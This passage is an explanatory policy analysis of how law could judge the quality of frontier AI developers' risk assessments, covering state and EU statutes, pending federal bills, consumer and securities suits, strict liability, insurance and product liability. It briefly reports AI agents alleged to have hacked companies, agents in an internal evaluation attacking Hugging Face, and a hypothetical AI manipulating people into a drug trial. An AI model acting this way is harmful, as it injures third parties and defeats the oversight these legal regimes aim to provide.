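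This would give developers a clear target and a reason to accept outside review. It would also let experts update the standard faster than courts can. But the verifiers would compete for clients, and a developer would prefer a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for leniency, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. They also propose safe harbours, but these would mainly protect people who test AI systems in good faith, and would have to leave victims able to bring a claim.

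Invented figures can show why the auditor's strictness matters. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 assessments are careless, and that an attack follows 3% of the careless assessments and 1% of the careful ones. Two auditors each pass 95% of the careful assessments, but the strict auditor passes 40% of the careless ones and the lenient auditor passes 90%.

| Auditor | Careless assessments that pass | Careful assessments that pass | Chance that the assessment was careless, if an attack follows |
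|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (no audit) | 800 (no audit) | 43% |
| Strict | 80 | 760 | 24% |
| Lenient | 180 | 760 | 42% |

The strict auditor's certificate is real evidence of care, but nearly a quarter of the attacks on models that auditor passed would follow a careless assessment. If the certificate were a complete defence, the victims of those attacks would get no compensation. The lenient auditor's certificate is almost worthless as evidence, but a statute that treated all licensed auditors alike would give both developers the same protection.

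A rebuttable presumption would handle this better than a complete defence, provided that plaintiffs can see how often developers fail the auditor's review. The presumption should cover only the models, versions and dangers that the auditor examined. It should not apply if the developer withheld a relevant result from the auditor, since a company would otherwise gain most by hiding the most important finding. In the network case, if the certificate covered the 100 trials but not how the staff had scored them, the bank could still prove that careless scoring caused its loss.

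## What do AI laws already require of these assessments?

No American law in force specifies how careful a frontier developer's risk assessment must be. California's legislature passed a bill requiring "reasonable care" in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring developers to publish summaries of their assessments, follow their own safety frameworks and avoid misleading statements about the danger. The European Union is stricter about method and requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art.

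### The standard California vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

Before training, a developer would have needed a written protocol with a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Before release, it would have had to assess the model, keep records of the tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This ban did not mention care, so a developer might have broken it despite a careful assessment.

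The bill also listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the "quality and rigor" with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk.

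The developer that counted refusals as failed attacks might have done well on the second point and badly on the fourth. Matching its competitors would have counted in its favor but would not have been decisive, much as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, so the bill largely clarified an existing duty. The standard was not new, but the bill would also have required yearly audits and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and it would have introduced large penalties. A first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used in training, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing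 power.

Brookings reports that legislators weakened the bill at Anthropic's request, so that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The final text appears to let the attorney general sue in somewhat more cases, because it put roughly this limit on penalties but listed court orders as a remedy without it.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever people used them for. He did not reject the idea of reasonable care.

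### What three states require instead

California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of SB 53. The words "due care" appear only in SB 53's opening legislative findings, not in any of the duties it imposes (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

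The main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

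The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this. The New York act rewrote the state's RAISE Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
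| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish assessment summaries with new models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three sets a minimum standard for the assessment itself. If a developer's framework promised to test a version of the model without refusals, skipping that test would break the law. If the framework promised only "appropriate testing", the developer might comply by running 100 badly scored trials. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks. New York may be better able to discourage this, because its law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and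 a new office in the state's financial regulator can make further rules.

New York had briefly gone further. The version the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement, signed in March 2026 according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, has no such rule. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

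Those penalties are small compared with what a developer can save by testing less. In the earlier example, the developer would run the $20 million evaluation only if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeded $30 million. A $1 million fine would not change that decision unless a court counted many separate violations.

The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directed the model step by step in the $10 billion network attack, the developer may not have had to assess that risk under these laws. For biological weapons, however, the definition covers expert-level help that a model gives to a person.

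### What an Illinois auditor would check

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor must have relevant technical experience and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents where reasonably necessary. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

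The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main section, including by following its own framework. This is narrower than judging whether the model is safe or the framework is good. Under the vetoed California bill, an auditor would have checked compliance with duties of reasonable care.

But the Illinois audit may be more demanding than it looks. The section that the auditor checks also bans misleading safety statements, with an exception for reasonable ones. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section would have to assess whether the developer had reasonable grounds for its published conclusions.

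### When an honest mistake breaks the law

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill. New York and Illinois adopted the same wording.

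A developer must meet both conditions, so honesty alone is not enough. Suppose the developer in the network case had been assessing a risk that the law covers. Its report might contain one of these statements.

| Published statement | What had happened | How a court might see it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into a bank | Staff sincerely counted refusals as failed attacks | Honest but unreasonable |
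| The model cannot break into a bank | Managers left out one successful attempt | Neither honest nor reasonable |
| The model failed all 100 trials | Staff counted refusals and did not mention it | Literally true but misleading |
| The model failed 100 trials without refusals, so a success rate of up to 3% remains possible | Staff tested carefully | Accurate, even if an attack follows |

This exception is the nearest thing in American AI law to a standard of care for risk assessments. A large developer must publish a summary of its results, so it can't avoid the standard by keeping them private. If the summary turns out to be wrong, the court has to decide what evidence the company had and whether it justified the statement. Much of the proof would be the same as in a negligence trial, but the state could sue before anyone was hurt. The law does not specify who must prove that a statement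 was reasonable, though courts often put that burden on the party that relies on an exception.

SB 53's standard applies to what a developer says, not directly to how it tests. A company that tests carelessly but happens to be right has made no false statement. The FTC's advertising rule is stricter because it requires a reasonable basis even for a claim that proves true. SB 53 does give developers a reason to report uncertainty, since a developer with weak evidence can comply by making a modest claim.

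Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would be a borderline case. The company's private estimate narrowly supported the statement, but readers of the public version could not tell how small the margin was. A court would first have to decide whether the statement was about catastrophic risk.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because silence is safer than a statement that someone might later call misleading. The required summaries limit this problem, and the exception protects a sensible estimate that proves wrong. But a developer could still write very short summaries, and its executives could say less in interviews.

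### What these laws give the victims

The New York and Illinois laws expressly do not create a private right to sue for violations. In California, only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. The bank in the network case would therefore have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

All three laws leave existing rights and remedies in place, so a developer that complies with them must still take reasonable care, and a violation may help a plaintiff prove carelessness. The laws also help plaintiffs obtain evidence, because developers must keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years and explain any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. The bank's lawyers would know which documents to request, and a developer that changed a threshold after a worrying test would already have had to explain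 the change publicly.

California's Unfair Competition Law may offer another route, since it lets some private plaintiffs seek a court order against practices that other statutes forbid, but it would not let the bank recover its $10 billion.

### Europe's state of the art

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

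The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it agree to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Their efforts to elicit a model's capabilities should match what a realistic attacker could do, so a test that counted refusals as failures to do the task would fall short. Their risk limits should include a safety margin for errors in the assessment, and they should usually bring in independent evaluators.

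The Code describes the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. That standard is more demanding than negligence law, which, as Choi explains, does not require developers to use cutting-edge research. A developer that missed a new elicitation technique might therefore breach its European duty even if an American jury would not find it negligent.

The word "standardised" favours established techniques, because a technique rarely becomes standard while it is still at the forefront. There are almost no settled protocols for testing AI agents, so the Commission will probably have to judge those tests by the Code's broader aims, such as whether they would give similar results if repeated and whether they resemble real attacks.

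OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show that they have another adequate way to comply. Signing does not guarantee compliance, and only following a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of it.

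The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market when the duties began into compliance. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which might affect whether it spends $20 million on an evaluation.

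The Act does not give injured people a claim for damages. They must rely on national law or on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which does not require proof of negligence. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence by AI companies easier to prove.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The main difference for a developer is how much its own judgment would still count.

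Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave the most room for that judgment because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could intervene against a dangerous model, but no federal rule would specify how thoroughly a developer must test beforehand.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release. The details of the approval test would matter at least as much as the requirement itself, because whether 100 trials without a failure were enough would depend on who had the burden of proof.

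The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators could watch how staff ran and scored a test instead of relying on a summary. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability, like Ramakrishnan's proposal, would help Hugging Face more than the bank in the network case. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

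Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for deliberate misuse too.

### What companies tell their customers

State attorneys general can already challenge safety claims without an AI statute, because all states forbid deceptive business practices. A state generally has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. In most states, it does not have to prove that anyone was injured.

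On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The states filed separately but coordinated through the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety while the company undermined safety for profit. They also accuse OpenAI of harming children and creating agents that hacked other companies. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

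Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, writes that the states are challenging what OpenAI said about its model, not the model's danger. The case still raises the questions a negligence jury would face, because a court can't decide whether a company lied about "adequate" testing without some idea of what adequate testing is. The states would have an easier time challenging a specific claim that internal records contradict, such as a promise to run a test that nobody ran. Courts often dismiss a company's vague praise of its own safety as something no reasonable person would rely on.

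Careful wording in a system card could help OpenAI here. It called its test results for Astra a "lower bound", which is hard to portray as a promise of safety. But few consumers read system cards, so the states may concentrate on advertising, help pages and interviews. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a suit filed in June, opens by disputing material from OpenAI's page on parental controls.

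Florida also claims negligence and strict liability and wants up to $10,000 for each deceptive practice violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the penalties for 3,000 customers could reach $30 million. Old consumer laws could therefore cost a developer far more than the new AI laws.

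California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk. Alabama's attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe violated consumer law. Alabama's theory is close to negligence, because failing to make a product safe could itself violate the law, even if the company made no false statement.

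### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must describe the risks in a registration statement. Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 cover risk factors (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The statement warns that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

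Critics find these warnings inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, wants a second document for the public, objecting that the company says little about risks to anyone but investors. The assessment summaries that state laws require are a limited version of such a document.

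Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission. The company is liable even if it was honest and careful. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can usually defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. This defense already sets a standard of care for how directors and banks check the company's claims about safety in the statement.

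In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says it believes its safeguards are adequate, without mentioning that its staff counted refusals as failures, could mislead in the same way.

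Warnings don't always protect a company either. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over warnings that described privacy failures as a possibility after Google had discovered one. A future plaintiff could compare the risks that Anthropic's filing describes as possible with what its staff knew when it filed.

Investors who won would recover only what they lost on their shares. The bank would get nothing from their suit, but it could still use the filing as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen the danger.

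## Would strict liability make the question unnecessary?

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for the harm its model caused however careful it had been, so the victims of the network attack would not have to prove that 100 trials were too few. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, favours the rule partly because negligence law might force judges and juries to decipher cutting-edge research. But the quality of the risk assessment would still matter at several other points in most of these lawsuits.

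Strict liability would also make the developer pay for its own errors. In the earlier example, an untested model carried $100 million of expected harm, and a $20 million evaluation would have halved it. A developer that always pays for the harm expects to lose $100 million without the evaluation and $70 million with it, so it runs the evaluation without a court having to decide how much testing is enough. But victims would still have to show that the attacker used the developer's model, and if they rarely could, the developer would again save money by skipping the evaluation.

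### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

American law applies strict liability to a few activities, such as keeping wild animals and blasting with explosives. Under a standard jury instruction, Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, the person responsible is liable "regardless of the amount of care used". Maine's highest court adopted strict liability in 2009, in a case brought by homeowners who said a contractor's blasting had damaged their property (reproduced by Open Casebook). The homeowners still had to prove that the blasting caused the damage.

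Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces the American Law Institute's modern test in its teaching materials. An activity is abnormally dangerous if:

- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care; and
- it is not in common use.

Frontier AI might meet both conditions. Developers admit that their safeguards are imperfect, and only a handful of companies train these models.

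However, a judge can't apply the first condition without assessing how capable the model is and how well its safeguards work. The developer would offer its 100 failed trials as evidence that the risk was small, and the judge would have to decide whether an expert could rely on them. A careless test could even help the developer at this stage. If proper testing would have prevented the attack, reasonable care is enough to control the danger, and the ordinary negligence rule applies.

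A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The trial judge had held the shipper strictly liable. According to Sykes, a law professor at Stanford, the appeals court reversed that decision, ruling that shipping the chemical was not abnormally dangerous because careful maintenance and inspection could prevent such leaks. Courts have rarely extended the doctrine to new activities since.

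The second condition may become harder to meet. Ramakrishnan expects more and more companies to build models with highly dangerous abilities, and a widespread activity doesn't qualify for strict liability. Shavell (2018) found that only the United States limits strict liability to uncommon activities, which exempts common ones however dangerous they are.

The bank in the network case would have two further problems, and its claim would probably fail under existing law. Courts generally refuse to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. They reason that selling a gun is not dangerous in itself, though misusing one is. The doctrine also traditionally covers physical harm, as Porcaro concedes, so a court would have to extend it to cover stolen data or money.

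### Weil's case for a stricter rule

Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to the creation of advanced AI systems, as the law does to blasting or keeping a tiger. He argues that a developer could use every known safeguard on a model that can shut down a city's power grid and still leave too much risk. The responsible choice might be to hold the model back until safeguards improve, and he doubts that a court applying negligence law would ever consider that choice.

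Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, adds that strict liability works even when experts disagree about the danger. A regulator must decide how much risk is acceptable before writing a rule. Under strict liability, a developer that believes its model is harmless can release it, but must pay for any harm the model causes.

Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can already treat releasing a model as careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He is probably right about the law, but Weil may be right about what juries will do, because it is easier to fault a company for a missing test than to decide that it should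 never have released a model with millions of legitimate users.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability ignores benefits the developer can't charge for. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer has to pay for the theft, it has a reason to make the model refuse honest students too. Weil would use subsidies to reward those benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough to affect which questions a model answers.

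### The July 2026 model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) largely avoids this objection by covering only catastrophes. It is a draft for state legislatures to adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to apply the two conditions. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused:

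- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure; or
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which explains the bill, argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the companies have access to the evidence. Under the bill, every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover a share from the others. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its liability.

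The network attack would probably qualify if it disrupted the financial system. If the attacker only stole money and data, lawyers would have to argue over whether the theft was property damage. Victims of a smaller attack that met none of the four conditions would still have to prove negligence.

The bill has a different rule for developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let other people run and modify it. These developers would be liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years. A court would decide what a developer could have foreseen by looking at its threat models and evaluations, and at what the developer would have learned from better tests.

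### When the loss is bigger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns, so damages beyond that amount give it no further reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures, and the final column assumes that a negligence court requires the advanced programme.

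| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost: strict liability | Developer's expected cost: negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

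The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer ignores all harm above $5 billion and so chooses the basic one. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced one, which frees it from all liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence works better when a company might go bankrupt.

But a negligence standard that required the comprehensive programme wouldn't make this developer choose it either, because the developer would rather buy the basic one and risk losing everything. The developer would need about $30 billion in assets before that standard worked, and about $38 billion before strict liability did. The leading developers are worth much more than that. For them, the problem would arise with catastrophes costing trillions, which could justify far more expensive precautions.

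Weil's solution is to award punitive damages after near misses. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial, some of whom suffer severe side effects. The company could afford to pay for those injuries, but the deception suggests that a similar system might do something much worse. A court would therefore also make the company pay for the larger risk it had taken.

Punitive damages for near misses can cover the risk of a catastrophe only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, damages of $10 billion per near miss would be enough. If there are only ten, each award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay.

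Current law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil therefore expects his proposal to need legislation. The proposal would also require courts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not occur, which is much harder than deciding whether 100 trials were enough.

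### Harms that nobody knows how to prevent

Choi, who prefers customary care, thinks the usual economic argument for strict liability may not apply to AI. If a company knows better than anyone else how to reduce a harm, strict liability forces it to use that knowledge or pay for the harm. But if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, the rule only penalizes them, without bringing out any information.

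This is a good objection for dangers that no existing test could reveal, but it doesn't help a developer that counted refusals as failed attacks, since its staff could easily have found the mistake. Even when nobody has a solution, a penalty can be useful because it gives the company a reason to delay release. Choi accepts that strict liability is the right choice for people who think AI is not ready for the public.

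### Insurers as judges of risk

If developers had to insure themselves against these losses, an insurer would judge the risk assessment before release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes companies safer. Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes. An insurer can counteract this by inspecting the company, charging more for higher risks or refusing coverage. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

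Trout concludes that insurers could significantly reduce the risks from frontier AI, but probably won't unless the government intervenes. He suggests a law requiring developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He says it should encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own, and stop developers from relying on their own subsidiaries for this insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain business from such a law, though he says it did not fund the study.

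The premium would depend heavily on the assessment. In the example of a dated forecast, the evaluators' estimates of the probability of a $10 billion attack ranged from 0.1% to 2%. An insurer would have to charge $10 million at the low end and $200 million at the high end to cover the expected loss. The insurer would have good reason to ask how the staff had scored the trials, and unlike a jury, it could demand better tests before release. But it would have very few past losses to check its prices against, and if it were a mutual, its owners would be the companies it was supposed to discipline.

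### When the model is a product

Product liability also seems to avoid the question, because it depends on whether a product was defective, not whether the company was careless. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, but an AI model's dangerous abilities are more likely to be a matter of design. Many courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. As Choi notes, reasonableness now governs most of product liability.

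In the network case, the victims would point to the developer's threat model to show that it could foresee an attack. They would argue that a safer design was available, such as stronger safeguards or access limited to vetted organisations. The developer would reply that its trials had shown no need for either, and the jury would have to decide whether those trials were any good.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a second draft from the same month, makes this explicit. It would treat frontier models as products and tell courts to consider whether the testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence". Courts would look at capability evaluations, attempts to break the safeguards, and whether the developer tested again after changing the model. If a developer could not produce its test records, a court could assume they were unfavourable.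 So under the institute's proposals, courts would ignore the quality of the assessment in most catastrophe cases but examine it closely in the rest.

American courts have not settled whether AI systems are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the boy who became dependent on a chatbot, a federal trial judge ruled in 2025 that the chatbot app was a product. The ruling covered claims about defects in the app, not about the ideas it expressed. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 report that the companies had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Courts have also disagreed about other software. A Missouri appeals court called Lyft's ride-hailing app a product, but a California state court ruled that social media platforms were not products.

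Even if a model is a product, strict product liability applies only when a company sells or distributes it. It doesn't cover models that someone steals or that the developer uses only internally. Hugging Face probably could not bring a product liability claim against OpenAI, since the agents that attacked it were running in an internal evaluation.

### Europe's defence of undiscoverable defects

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. If a company refuses to comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

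The company has a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997 the EU's highest court held that a similar defence in the old directive depended on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the industry usually did. A developer whose risk assessment counted refusals as failures could not meet this demanding standard, because other evaluators already knew how to avoid that mistake.

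A developer whose model was attacked with a prompting trick invented four months after release would have a better argument. But the defence also takes account of knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, and a company that runs a model on its own servers never gives up control. If the attack came six months after release, the developer would probably be expected to know about the trick by then.

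The bank itself could not claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury and damage to their property or data, but not damage to property they use exclusively for work.

### Punitive damages and missing evidence

Even under strict liability, victims would want to prove recklessness, because doing so could win them punitive damages. The institute's catastrophe bill leaves other claims in place, so the bank could also sue for negligence. The developer would therefore still have a reason to avoid creating evidence of what it knew.

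Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this problem worse. Suppose a developer can either offer a model through its own servers, which keep logs, or publish the weights, which makes misuse easier to commit and harder to trace. Publishing reduces the chance that victims can prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence law, choosing the riskier release without a good reason could itself be a breach, but under strict liability the developer would face no extra penalty for that choice.
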